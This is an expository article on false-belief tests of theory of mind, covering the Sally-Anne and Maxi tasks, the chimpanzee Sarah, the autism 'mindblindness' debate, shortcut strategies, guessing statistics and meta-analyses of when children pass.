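# False-belief tests of theory of mind and their validity for children, animals and AI systems

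## Why psychologists test for false beliefs

A false-belief test is a short story or acted scene that psychologists use to find out whether someone can work out what another person wrongly believes. In the best-known version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, another girl, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the person being tested where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

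The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. Four-year-olds tend to get this right, while younger children tend to say the box. Developmental psychologists have used tests of this kind since 1983, and researchers have since given versions of them to infants, apes and AI language models. The reasoning behind the test goes back to a 1978 argument about a chimpanzee.

### What it means to attribute a belief

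Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. People do this all day without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman rummaging in her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase. They called the ability a "theory" because mental states cannot be observed directly and must be inferred, and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They did not require the theory to be good or complete. Later writers have used the phrase in different ways, and *Vicarious representation* (2020) notes that there is no consensus on its exact meaning. The broad definition leaves open whether people attribute mental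 states by applying something like a theory or by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

Attributing a belief to someone means taking them to hold that the world is a certain way. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" names a person (Sally), an attitude (thinking, rather than hoping or doubting) and a content (the marble is in the basket). The whole sentence can be true even if its content is false. Someone who thinks the marble is elsewhere can therefore attribute this belief to Sally, but to do so they have to represent a description of the world that they reject and keep track of the fact that Sally accepts it.

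A belief doesn't predict behavior by itself, though. Sally will go to the basket only if she wants the marble. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point about animals in one of the replies to Premack and Woodruff, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978). He argued that an animal's actions show what it thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. The Sally story makes her wish obvious, so only her belief has to be worked out.

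### Sarah and the videotapes

Premack and Woodruff wanted to know whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old who had lived in the laboratory since before her first birthday, had learned a simplified visual language there, and was used to watching television. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead in the first tape and lay outside the bars in the second. In the third, a box blocked his reach, and in the fourth, the box was also loaded with cement blocks. Near the end of each tape, the trainer froze the picture, gave Sarah two photographs, and left the room to avoid cueing her. One photograph showed an action that would solve the man's problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell.

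Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks, and Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee does not see why anyone would unload a box before moving it. They then tried problems that did not involve food. In these, for instance, an actor struggled to get out of a locked cage or shivered beside a heater that had gone out. Sarah matched the key to the cage and the burning wick to the heater without a mistake. When she had to choose between an intact, a twisted and a broken key, or between similar variants for the other problems, she made one error in 12 trials.

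Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose (getting the bananas) and knowledge or belief (about how to get them). They also considered two other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, which they called empathy. To test for empathy, they filmed the banana problems again with a second actor, "Bill", whom Sarah did not much like, and offered her photographs of mishaps alongside the solutions. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for Bill. If she had only been picking what she would do herself, she should have made similar choices for both men.

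That result counts against simple empathy, but it has little bearing on belief, because Sarah could favour mishaps for Bill without any idea of what he thought. The experiment that came closest to testing for belief used a four-year-old girl and a grown woman facing the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah would expect the child to know less. She picked the correct solution five times out of six for each. Premack and Woodruff called the outcome indeterminate, partly because children of about that age can do all six tasks. The claim that Sarah attributed beliefs therefore rested on the original videotapes, and critics focused on those.

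### What the philosophers objected

The lasting objection was that Sarah may have solved the problem herself. She knew what bananas were for and, more or less, how to get at them, so she could pick the photograph of a solution without considering what the man was thinking. The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* concludes that in any later experiment, the observer's own state of mind has to differ from that of the person observed. Otherwise the observer can answer from her own state of mind and be right about the other person's by luck.

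Bennett also worried that Sarah might have been choosing what she would like to see rather than predicting what the man would do. Even if she was predicting, she might have used what Bennett called "purely behavioural computations", without considering anyone's thoughts. He proposed testing whether Sarah thinks the man knows that *this* heater is unplugged, rather than whether she thinks he knows that heaters need plugging in. An experimenter can manipulate what the man knows about a particular situation, for example by letting Sarah see someone turn the key while the man is looking elsewhere, or sneak a box away behind a screen. The experimenter would then give Sarah a stake in the outcome, so that her best move depends on what the man does next and her behaviour reveals her prediction.

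The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached much the same idea by considering a puppet show in his commentary *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978). As the philosopher Andrews retells it in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), Punch is about to push a box over a cliff, believing that Judy is inside. The children in the audience saw her slip out while his back was turned, and they squeal with joy. Their delight makes sense only if they understand that Punch is wrong. Dennett proposed a simpler test for chimpanzees. The chimpanzee watches someone move a banana from one box to another, and then the experimenter comes to fetch it. A chimpanzee with a theory of mind should expect the experimenter to go to the wrong box. Dennett recognized that it would be hard to get the chimpanzee to reveal what it expected. According to Andrews, a third philosopher, Gilbert Harman, independently made a similar proposal.

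Developmental psychologists took up the proposal first, with Hans Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 experiment on children, who can talk. The question about chimpanzees took longer. Thirty years after the Sarah paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) judged that chimpanzees understand what others want and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

### How a mistaken belief separates mind from world

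Suppose Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble to the box. Sally now correctly believes that the marble is in the box. A child could predict that she will look there by thinking about what she believes, or simply by reporting where the marble is. Both methods give the correct answer, so the experimenter can't tell which one the child used. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, describe the same situation with chocolate. Someone who knows that the chocolate is in the basket can expect a hungry person to look there just because the chocolate is there.

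If Sally leaves before Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, Sally will still believe it is in the basket. The child saw the move and believes it is in the box. Asked where Sally will look, the child will say "box" if she goes by where the marble is, what she herself believes, or where she would look. The child has a reason to say "basket" only if she considers what Sally saw and did not see. Sally's belief would normally match the child's own, but here they differ, so the child's answer depends on which one she used.

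| How the child answers | Sally watches the move | Sally is away during the move |
|---|---|---|
| Names the place where the marble is | Box (right) | Box (wrong) |
| Works out where Sally thinks it is | Box (right) | Basket (right) |
| Names the place where the marble was first | Basket (wrong) | Basket (right) |

The bottom row is a reason for caution. A false-belief test defeats anyone who answers from the present state of the world, but some other methods that ignore belief can still succeed. The two versions of the story differ visibly in whether Sally was in the room, and an observer might have learned that people go back to where they left things. Andrews reports the philosophers' thinking as a case against learned association, on the grounds that if two people behave differently in the same surroundings, the observer cannot be relying on the surroundings. That argument dismisses learned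 association a little too quickly, because it overlooks what the observer saw earlier. Bennett's own claim was more careful. He thought that with enough variation in what the actor sees and misses, predicting behavior without considering belief would need extremely complicated reasoning, while predicting it from belief would stay simple. Researchers have to show whether that is true for each experiment.

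The table's two columns also show why researchers run a true-belief version of the test, in which Sally knows everything, alongside the false-belief version. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*, closely followed Dennett's puppet show. They watched two-and-a-half-year-olds for signs of tension, such as bitten lips and furrowed brows, as a puppet went back to a box whose contents another puppet had spoiled. Sixteen children in the first experiment saw both kinds of story. On average, they showed tension in 31 per cent of trials when the returning puppet did not know about the damage, and in 28 per cent when it had seen the damage happen. Without the true-belief stories, the first figure would have looked like evidence that the children were tracking beliefs, as Dennett had described. The researchers suspected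 that the children felt sorry for a puppet who had suffered a mean trick, so they made the damage an accident in a second experiment with new children. These children showed tension in 44 per cent of trials when the puppet did not know about the damage and 6 per cent when it did.

Some philosophers think that understanding false belief is necessary for having the concept of belief. Donald Davidson, as Andrews explains, held that having this concept involves having the concepts of truth and falsity, so someone who could not conceive of a mistaken belief would lack the concept of belief. If false belief is instead only a convenient way to test for the concept, a child who fails may still understand belief and have had trouble with another part of the task. On Davidson's view, a child who cannot conceive of error lacks the concept, although a wrong answer about Sally may still have some other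 cause.

### How a right or wrong answer can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. The Sally test has high construct validity if children say "basket" because they have worked out what Sally thinks and "box" because they cannot, and low construct validity if their answers mostly depend on how well they follow a story with two characters and a change of scene.

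A child can understand what Sally believes and still give the wrong answer. Bloom and German point out that the child has to take the question as asking where Sally *will* look. A helpful three-year-old might hear it as asking where Sally *should* look, and say the box. This is a false negative, a failure by a subject that has the ability being tested. False negatives can also occur because the child must remember both hiding places and notice that Sally could not have seen the switch.

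A false positive is a pass by a subject that lacks the ability. The easiest way to get one is by guessing. With two containers, a child who hasn't followed the story will correctly say "basket" about half the time. Repeating the test with different stories largely rules out guessing, because the chance of guessing correctly on ten such stories in a row is one in 1,024.

Repeating the same kind of story does not expose a shortcut, which is any way of reaching the right answer without using the character's belief. A child who always names the first hiding place mentioned will correctly answer "basket", and she will be right in ten out of ten stories with the same structure. Her perfect score is a false positive, and more of the same testing only makes it more convincing. To detect the shortcut, the experimenter has to change the story so that the shortcut and the character's belief give different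 answers. For example, if Sally watches the move, she will look in the new hiding place, but this child will still say "basket".

Bloom and German criticize the false-belief test sharply in other respects, but they hold that passing it is informative even where failing is not, and that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be "big news". That is true if the subject passed by tracking the belief, meaning that its answers follow what Sally thinks and would change if her belief changed. Whether a right answer shows this depends on which shortcuts the subject could have used, and so on what it had encountered before the test. The chimpanzee Sarah had watched her trainers light the heater for years before anyone showed her a film of one that had gone out. A language model's training text almost certainly contains the Sally story, including the answer.

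## How the task is built and scored

Psychologists call the Sally story an unexpected-transfer task because someone moves an object while the character who put it away is absent. Sally may be a doll, a cartoon or a live actor, and the object may be a marble, another toy or a bar of chocolate. The order of events stays much the same, and each event adds something for the child to keep track of.

### The story, event by event

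When Sally puts her marble in the basket, the child has to tell two characters apart, see whose marble it is and remember where it went. When Sally leaves, the child has to notice that she has gone and understand that she can no longer see the room.

Anne now moves the marble from the basket to the box. The child must remember both where the marble was and where it is now. In the standard story, nobody tells the child that Sally is unaware of the move, so the child has to infer this from the fact that Sally was out of the room when it happened.

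When Sally comes back for her marble, some experimenters don't say that she wants it. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, told children that the character wanted her object now, so that no child would answer wrongly from thinking she had lost interest in it.

The experimenter then asks the test question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The child has to set aside her own knowledge that the marble is in the box. Bloom and German point out that she also has to override the rule that people go where the thing they want is. That rule usually works outside the laboratory because most beliefs are true. The wording of the question varies. Schidelko and colleagues asked where the character would go now, while *Mental files theory of mind* asked what Max, the absent character, would say if someone asked him where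 the marble was.

The experimenter also asks control questions to check whether the child followed the story. The memory question is "Where did Sally put the marble in the beginning?" and the reality question is "Where is the marble now?" Children usually get these right, and in *Mental files theory of mind* they answered 96 per cent correctly. The youngest children sometimes lose track of the story. In *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*, all the four-year-olds in the comparison group passed the memory question about a moved object, but only 89 per cent of three-year-olds did.

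Experimenters differ over what to do with a child who misses a control question. *Theory of Mind in Pre-school Aged Children* counted an answer to the test question only if the child also answered the control questions correctly. In one of their tasks in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) corrected children who missed the control questions and asked again. The choice affects the pass rate, since one team may exclude a child whom another would count as failing.

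Control questions are much more useful for explaining why a child fails than for confirming that a child who passes understands false belief. If a child knows where the marble was and where it is now but answers "box" to the test question, forgetting the story can't be the reason. But "basket" is the right answer to both the memory question and the test question, so a child who mistakes the test question for another question about where the marble started will answer everything correctly.

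For this reason experimenters also need the true-belief version of the story, which psychologists call a true-belief control. Schidelko and colleagues made the two versions differ in a single respect: Anne's counterpart moved the object either before or after the owner left. They explain that researchers devised the control for three-year-olds who fail the false-belief story, to show that such children can cope with the plot. Three-year-olds do generally pass it. (Older children, oddly, often don't.)

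### Maxi and the chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the original version in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Wimmer and Perner told children aged three to nine two stories of this kind and had them point to where the owner would look, according to the abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits.

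None of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of children between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine. Children who picked one of the two cupboards at random would get both stories right about a quarter of the time, so the youngest children had a consistent but wrong way of answering rather than guessing. Forgetting explains little of the four-to-six-year-olds' difficulty, because they had forgotten the first hiding place in only about 20 per cent of the cases where they made a mistake.

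Wimmer and Perner then continued the story. Maxi wants either to tell a friend where the chocolate is or to mislead a rival. Because he thinks it is in the blue cupboard, he will send his friend there and his rival to the green cupboard, where it really is. To get this right, a child has to see that Maxi will give the true location while trying to lie. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also got this right 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. Their first answer is therefore harder to dismiss as a habit of naming the original hiding place, because children with that habit would have said that Maxi would send his rival to the blue cupboard.

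A different group of children heard a fuller story and had to recognise that one character was lying to another. This took much more than remembering who had seen what, because the children had to infer the plan to deceive from a conflict between the characters' goals. Four-year-olds called the statement a lie 28 per cent of the time, and five-year-olds did so 94 per cent of the time.

### Sally, Anne and autism

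Two years later, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) introduced the two-doll version in a study of autistic children, *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* They started from Leslie's theory of pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep the pretence separate from what she knows about bananas. Leslie thought this takes the same capacity as representing someone else's belief. Autistic children show little pretend play, so the researchers predicted that these children would have trouble with beliefs too.

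Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) compared 20 autistic children with 27 typically developing children and 14 children with Down's syndrome. They included the children with Down's syndrome to separate the effects of autism from those of general intellectual disability. They also measured each child's mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same score on an ability test.

| Group | Number | Average age | Average verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
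|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | Taken to equal age | 23 (85%) |

All 61 children could name the dolls, remember where the marble had been and say where it was. The 16 autistic children who failed did so on both trials, each time pointing to the marble's actual location, which on the second trial was the experimenter's pocket. A child who liked pointing to the box, or who was being contrary, would have had no particular reason to choose the pocket. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, and that the difficulty is specific to autism and largely independent of general intelligence. They noted that the four autistic children who passed might be exceptions.

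Passes are harder to interpret than failures in this design. Both trials were false-belief stories, so no child saw a version in which Sally watched the marble being moved. The 39 children who passed may have worked out what Sally thought, but they would have scored just as well by naming the place where the marble started.

### The dispute over "mindblindness"

Later writers expanded the 1985 result into a much larger claim, that autistic people in general are "mindblind" and cannot tell what others think, or even that others think. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* and rejected that claim. They point out that many autistic people pass false-belief tests and many other children fail them, including deaf and blind children and children with specific language impairment. They also cite research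 in which children with Down's syndrome do badly, contrary to the 1985 result.

Their main explanation for autistic groups' low scores is language. In the studies they review, spoken comprehension predicts nearly half of the variation in false-belief scores, and vocabulary can predict almost three quarters. Vocabulary predicts the scores better than an autism diagnosis does. Clinicians define autism partly by difficulty with communication, so a test that uses spoken stories and questions will tend to produce low scores in autistic groups whether or not they understand belief.

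Language difficulties can't fully explain the original study's results, because the autistic children had a higher verbal mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, who did far better. A vocabulary test may miss other language problems, such as trouble with grammar or with understanding the point of a question. But Bloom and German cite another result that language alone does not easily explain. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the picture shows. The story and the question resemble those in the Sally task, but nobody holds a mistaken belief. Older autistic children who fail the Sally task tend to pass this one.

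Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list several later studies in which autistic children did not do significantly worse than others on simple false-belief tests. They blame the original result partly on its small samples. That is fair, but small samples can also hide a real difference, so any small replication is open to the same objection. Their evidence that the tests correlate weakly with one another is harder to answer. Across 27 samples, two popular tests of theory of mind, one using short stories and the other photographs of eyes, had an average correlation of only 0.089, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Some studies even found no significant correlation between one false-belief task and another. If tests of the same ability give such different results for the same people, it is hard to say what any one of them measures.

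The argument continued in 2026, when the philosopher Travis LaCroix attacked the whole research programme in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026). He argues in *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026), a summary for general readers, that when autistic people passed a test, researchers called it too easy and introduced a harder one, and when results still did not fit, they widened the definition of theory of mind. He thinks a theory that survives in this way has stopped being scientific. Baron-Cohen, Leslie, Frith and thirteen co-authors replied in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?* (2026). They accuse LaCroix of ignoring a large number of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and conclude that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability" in theory of mind.

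That is a much weaker claim than mindblindness, and the pooled data fit it reasonably well. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions* combined studies that used still pictures to test how well people infer mental states. Autistic participants scored about half a standard deviation below people without a diagnosis. If scores follow the usual bell curve, around three in ten autistic people would score above the comparison group's average. The gap was almost twice as large for people with schizophrenia, and only a little smaller for people with depression than for autistic people. So autistic people score lower on average, but not every autistic person does, and people with some other conditions also score lower on average. Long, Catmur and Bird (2025) likewise say that it is an oversimplification to claim autistic people lack theory of mind. Their paper is summarised on *The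 theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a page from the autism research centre CRAE.

A group can have a lower average score because its members find it hard to represent beliefs, because they find the language hard, or for different reasons in different people. We can't tell which from the number of correct answers alone.

### The tube with a pencil in it

Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced a different task in 1987, the unexpected-contents task, in which a container holds something other than its label or look suggests. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sugar-coated chocolates, and asks what is inside. After the child says "Smarties", the experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains a pencil. She then closes it and asks what another child, who has not seen inside, will think is in there. She may also ask what the child thought was in the tube before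 they opened it. The right answer to both questions is "Smarties", but younger children tend to say "a pencil".

The Smarties task has a simpler plot than the Sally-Anne task, with one container, one surprise and no character who has to leave the room. The packaging has just misled the child herself, so *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) treats the question about her own earlier belief as a problem of recall.

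Perner, Leekam and Wimmer asked whether three-year-olds fail because they cannot yet conceive of a false belief or for a more ordinary reason, such as forgetting the essential facts or not realising what people normally expect to find in such a tube. The younger three-year-olds still had difficulty when they remembered the facts and when the experimenters made the normal expectation more explicit. Perner and his colleagues took this as support for a conceptual limit.

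Whether most children pass can depend on which of the two belief questions counts. In *False belief understanding and “cool” inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children*, all 98 children passed the control question. Of the 50 four-year-olds, 68 per cent correctly reported what they themselves had thought, 38 per cent correctly said what someone else would think, and 30 per cent got both right.

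Children can also pass this task with a shortcut, which is to name whatever is on the label. A true-belief version does not necessarily expose it. Pesch and colleagues showed children a sweet box with a key inside, replaced the key with real sweets and asked what a friend who had never looked inside would think was in the box. The correct answer is "sweets", so a child who reads off the label passes this version as easily as the original. The experimenter could detect the shortcut by letting the friend see the key in the box and then closing the box with the key still inside. The friend would then expect a key, and a child who relied on the label would answer incorrectly.

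### Which stories expose which strategies

The same kind of check works for Sally. Take four stories:

- **False belief.** Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves. Anne moves it to the box.
- **True belief.** Sally puts the marble in the basket and watches Anne move it to the box. She then leaves and comes back.
- **Swapped.** This is the false-belief story with the places exchanged, so the marble starts in the box and ends in the basket.
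- **Told.** This is the false-belief story with one addition. Before Sally looks for the marble, a friend she trusts tells her that Anne has put it in the box.

The table gives the answer each strategy produces. The crudest strategy, listed just before belief tracking, represents a child who simply prefers one of the words or one side.

| Strategy | False belief | True belief | Swapped | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
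| Where it is now | Box (wrong) | Box (right) | Basket (wrong) | Box (right) |
| Where it was first | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) | Box (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| The place mentioned last | Box (wrong) | Box (right) | Basket (wrong) | Box (right) |
| Where Sally last saw it | Basket (right) | Box (right) | Box (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Always "basket" | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) | Basket (wrong) | Basket (wrong) |
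| What Sally believes | Basket (right) | Box (right) | Box (right) | Box (right) |

On its own, the false-belief story detects only children who report where the marble really is and children who repeat the last place they heard. It detects the second group only if the storyteller mentions the box last. If the storyteller says "Anne puts it in the box after taking it out of the basket", a child who repeats the last place will answer "basket" and pass.

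Adding a true-belief story can identify children who simply name the first hiding place, but not every version of the story does this. Pesch and colleagues describe one in which someone moves the object away while its owner is out and then moves it back. The object's first place, its present place and the place where the owner last saw it are then the same, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the three the child used.

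*Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* mixed true-belief and false-belief items but did not count the true-belief items as measures of theory of mind, because a child can pass the true-belief story by saying where the marble is.

Swapping the hiding places detects a child who always answers with a favourite word, but not one who always names the first hiding place. Only the story in which a friend tells Sally about the move detects someone who answers with the place where Sally last saw the object. This strategy is the hardest to separate from belief tracking because most of Sally's beliefs in these stories come from what she sees. Once her friend tells her about the move, she believes the object is in the new place, although she last saw it in the old one.

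The told story gives the child one more character and one more event to remember, so a failure on it is harder to interpret. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the child could be following a slightly longer rule, that people look where they last saw a thing or last heard it was. The experimenter could test for this by having the friend whisper too quietly for Sally to hear, or speak a language she does not know, but a still longer rule could explain a pass on that version too.

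### Guessing

Using several items makes it easier to rule out guessing. A child who picks one of two places at random has a 1/2 chance of being right on one item. If she guesses independently each time, her chance of getting all *k* items right is 1/2^*k*, which is 25 per cent for two items, about 6 per cent for four and under 2 per cent for six. With three equally likely places, the chance is 1/3^*k*.

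The formula applies only if passing requires a perfect score. If the experimenter allows one mistake in four items, five of the sixteen equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers count as a pass, one with no mistakes and four with a single mistake. A guesser then passes 31 per cent of the time instead of 6.

It also assumes that the guesses are independent. A child who guesses "basket" on the first item may keep saying "basket". If the basket is always the right answer, her chance of a perfect score stays at one half however many items there are. Swapping the places in some stories removes this problem, because no single word is then right every time.

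Children's answers look very unlike guesses. In *Mental files theory of mind*, each child answered questions about two false-belief stories, and success on one correlated with success on the other at 0.88. Independent guessing would give a correlation near 0. Most children got both right or both wrong, which suggests that each had a consistent way of arriving at an answer.

But that way may be a shortcut, which the formula does not account for. A child who always names the first hiding place will answer every ordinary false-belief item correctly, however many there are.

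Mixing in true-belief items helps only if the experimenter reports the two kinds separately. Suppose a test has six false-belief items and six true-belief items, and Sally watches the marble being moved only in the true-belief ones. A child who always says where the marble is gets the true-belief items right and the others wrong. A child who always names the first hiding place does the reverse, and a guesser gets about half of each kind right. All three average around 50 per cent overall, but their separate scores differ. Even separate scores cannot distinguish a child who reasons about Sally's belief from one who goes only by where she last saw the marble. Both would get all twelve items right every time, which a guesser would do only once in 4,096 attempts.

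## When children pass, and what failure means

By the late 1990s, psychologists had tested thousands of children on false-belief stories but disagreed about the results. Some reported that three-year-olds fail and four-year-olds pass. Others had obtained correct answers from three-year-olds by simplifying the story, and a few doubted that there was any sharp change with age. To test these claims, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. The studies contained 591 conditions, each a group of children who heard one version of the task. The main analyses use the 362 conditions in which children judged someone else's belief, few children dropped out and nearly all answered the control questions correctly.

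### From mostly wrong to mostly right

At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. At 44 months, they were right half the time. Groups aged 41 months or younger did reliably worse than chance, and groups aged 48 months or older did reliably better.

Wellman and colleagues described the rise with an equation. A straight line fits percentages badly because they cannot go below 0 or above 100, so they worked with the odds of a right answer, which are the share of right answers, *p*, divided by the share of wrong ones, 1 − *p*. The natural logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with age in months:

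ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age

At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and *p*, the share of right answers, is 50 per cent. Each extra month multiplies the odds by 1.09, so *p* is 52 per cent at 45 months. A year multiplies the odds by 2.94, so *p* is about 75 per cent at 56 months.

The same equation gives 33 per cent correct answers at the third birthday, 59 per cent at the fourth and 81 per cent at the fifth, so about two in five answers are still wrong at the fourth birthday. When psychologists say that children pass at four, they mean that four-year-olds as a group do better than guessing.

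### What a score below chance reveals

Suppose a child answers twenty questions and gets only four right. Someone guessing would score that low less than once in a hundred attempts, so the child must be using a method that regularly leads her to the wrong place. The wrong place is where the object really is, so we can tell that her method is to choose the object's real location.

A score near 50 per cent is much less informative, because the children may be confused, bored or unable to understand the question. A group can also average 50 per cent without anyone guessing, if half the children understand false belief and the other half always name the real place. Wellman and colleagues found that, across 52 reports, children gave the same kind of answer to a second, similar story 84 per cent of the time on average, and 81 per cent in groups younger than 44 months. Answers were less consistent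 in groups that scored closer to 50 per cent, which suggests that some children guess around the age when their answers change from wrong to right.

We still cannot tell from a low score whether a child does not understand that people act on mistaken beliefs or just cannot stop herself from naming the marble's real location. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by making the task easier.

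### Changes that help and changes that do not

Children did about equally well whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he thought, what he knew or what he would say. Results were also similar for dolls, drawings and real people, and for the unexpected-transfer and unexpected-contents tasks. Four other changes to the task did improve children's performance.

| Change to the task | Multiplies the odds of a right answer by | Right answers at 44 months, up from 50% |
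|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or swaps the object to trick the character | 1.90 | 66% |
| The child helps to make the move or swap | 1.96 | 66% |
| The experimenter states or pictures the character's belief | 1.92 | 66% |
| The object is gone by the time of the question | 2.17 | 68% |

By the equation above, each of these changes improves performance as much as being seven to nine months older. The last one is especially useful for working out why children fail, because if Maxi's mother uses up the chocolate, it no longer has a real location that the child might be tempted to give as the answer.

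All four changes helped older children as much as younger ones, and none raised the youngest above chance. When the chocolate was gone, for example, the youngest children stopped being systematically wrong and scored about 50 per cent. Wellman and colleagues calculated that even in a task combining trickery, a stated belief and a missing object, children would reliably answer well only from 40 months. One study came close to testing this by combining trickery, a missing object and the child's own participation. The children in it averaged 39 months and gave 14 right answers out of 38.

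Children of 30 and 36 months stood out from this pattern in a study where Cookie Monster announced, "I think my cookie is in the red box", and the experimenter then asked where he thought his cookie was. Both groups were right more than 85 per cent of the time, but a child could pass by repeating what Cookie Monster had just said. Scores on an easier task can therefore rise either because it reveals an ability that the usual task hides or because it lets children pass without that ability, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

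Age, country and the four changes in the table together account for 55 per cent of the variation in scores between conditions. Age alone accounts for 39 per cent. Both figures are based on group averages, so they do not show how well these factors predict a particular child's answer.

### Hong Kong, Canada and elsewhere

Most of the children in these studies lived in Western countries, although a few conditions came from Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru, whose children also improved with age. Liu, Wellman and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Theory of Mind Development in Chinese Children* (2008), with 196 conditions from mainland China and Hong Kong and 155 from the United States and Canada.

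Children in Canada, the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong all moved from mostly wrong to mostly right answers at a similar rate, but at different ages. Canadian children did better than chance from about 38 months, and Hong Kong children only from about 64. At the same age, the odds of a right answer were 13 times as high in Canada as in Hong Kong. This means that at an age when half of the Canadian answers are right, only about 7 per cent of the Hong Kong answers are. Mainland Chinese and American children fell in between and were close to each other.

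Nobody has a good explanation for the delay in Hong Kong. Children with older siblings and bilingual children tend to do better on false-belief tests, and both are more common in Hong Kong than on the mainland, so these factors would predict the opposite result. The laboratory that supplied all the Hong Kong data also tested mainland children, who did better, so its methods seem less likely to explain the delay. Liu and colleagues had almost no information about family income or education. Whatever the cause, a five-year-old in Hong Kong who fails the test may be developing normally for a child there.

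### Children's own mistakes and other people's

Wellman and colleagues found no reliable difference between how well children answered questions about their own earlier beliefs, as in the Smarties task, and how well they answered questions about someone else's. This seemed to count against the theory that people understand others by imagining being in their place, since on that theory children should understand their own beliefs first. If children instead acquire a general concept of belief, they should be able to apply it to themselves and others at about the same time.

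In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) ran two further meta-analyses, the larger covering 244 groups, and then pooled results from 1,231 children aged 36 to 60 months tested in his own laboratory. In all three analyses, young three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older four-year-olds did better on the question about another person.

The difference is small. Across all ages in the pooled data, children were right 55 per cent of the time about others and 52 per cent about themselves. Sobel calculated that an experiment with 200 three-year-olds and 200 four-year-olds would detect the crossover less than half the time. Individual studies can easily show a different pattern, as in the Italian study described earlier, where four-year-olds were much better on their own beliefs. The order of the questions does not seem to explain the crossover.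 Sobel's laboratory always asked about the other person first, but the crossover also appears in studies that asked about the child first.

Sobel tentatively suggests that young children have some direct access to their own states of mind. Once they understand that beliefs can change, the question about themselves becomes harder, because they have to remember what they thought before they learned the truth. Neither the imagination theory nor a single general concept of belief predicts this crossover. The crossover also means that the many researchers who add the two answers into one score may be combining measures of somewhat different things.

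### Beliefs about beliefs

Children take longer to understand what one person thinks another person thinks, which psychologists call a second-order belief. Suppose Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, and Anne does not know that Sally saw. The experimenter asks where *Anne* thinks Sally will look.

The right answer is the basket. A child will say the box if they name the marble's real location, or consider only what Sally believes or only what Anne believes about the marble. The child has to work out what Anne believes about Sally's belief. Perner and Wimmer introduced a task of this type in 1985. Children generally pass at around six or seven, and somewhat earlier if the story is short and simple. A child who already understands that beliefs can be false doesn't need to understand a new kind of mental state to solve the task, so part of the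 delay may come from the extra steps they have to remember.

### A new concept or fewer obstacles

Wellman and colleagues think that three-year-olds do not yet have the concept of belief. Young children can explain much of what people do by what those people want, see and feel. On this view, children come to understand between the ages of two and a half and five that people also act on a representation of the world, which may be wrong.

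The rival view is that children have the concept earlier but still have to develop the memory, language and self-control they need to show it. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, calls supporters of this view nativists and their opponents empiricists, and says that both camps remained "firmly entrenched" for two decades after the test appeared. They then began to argue about studies of where infants look.

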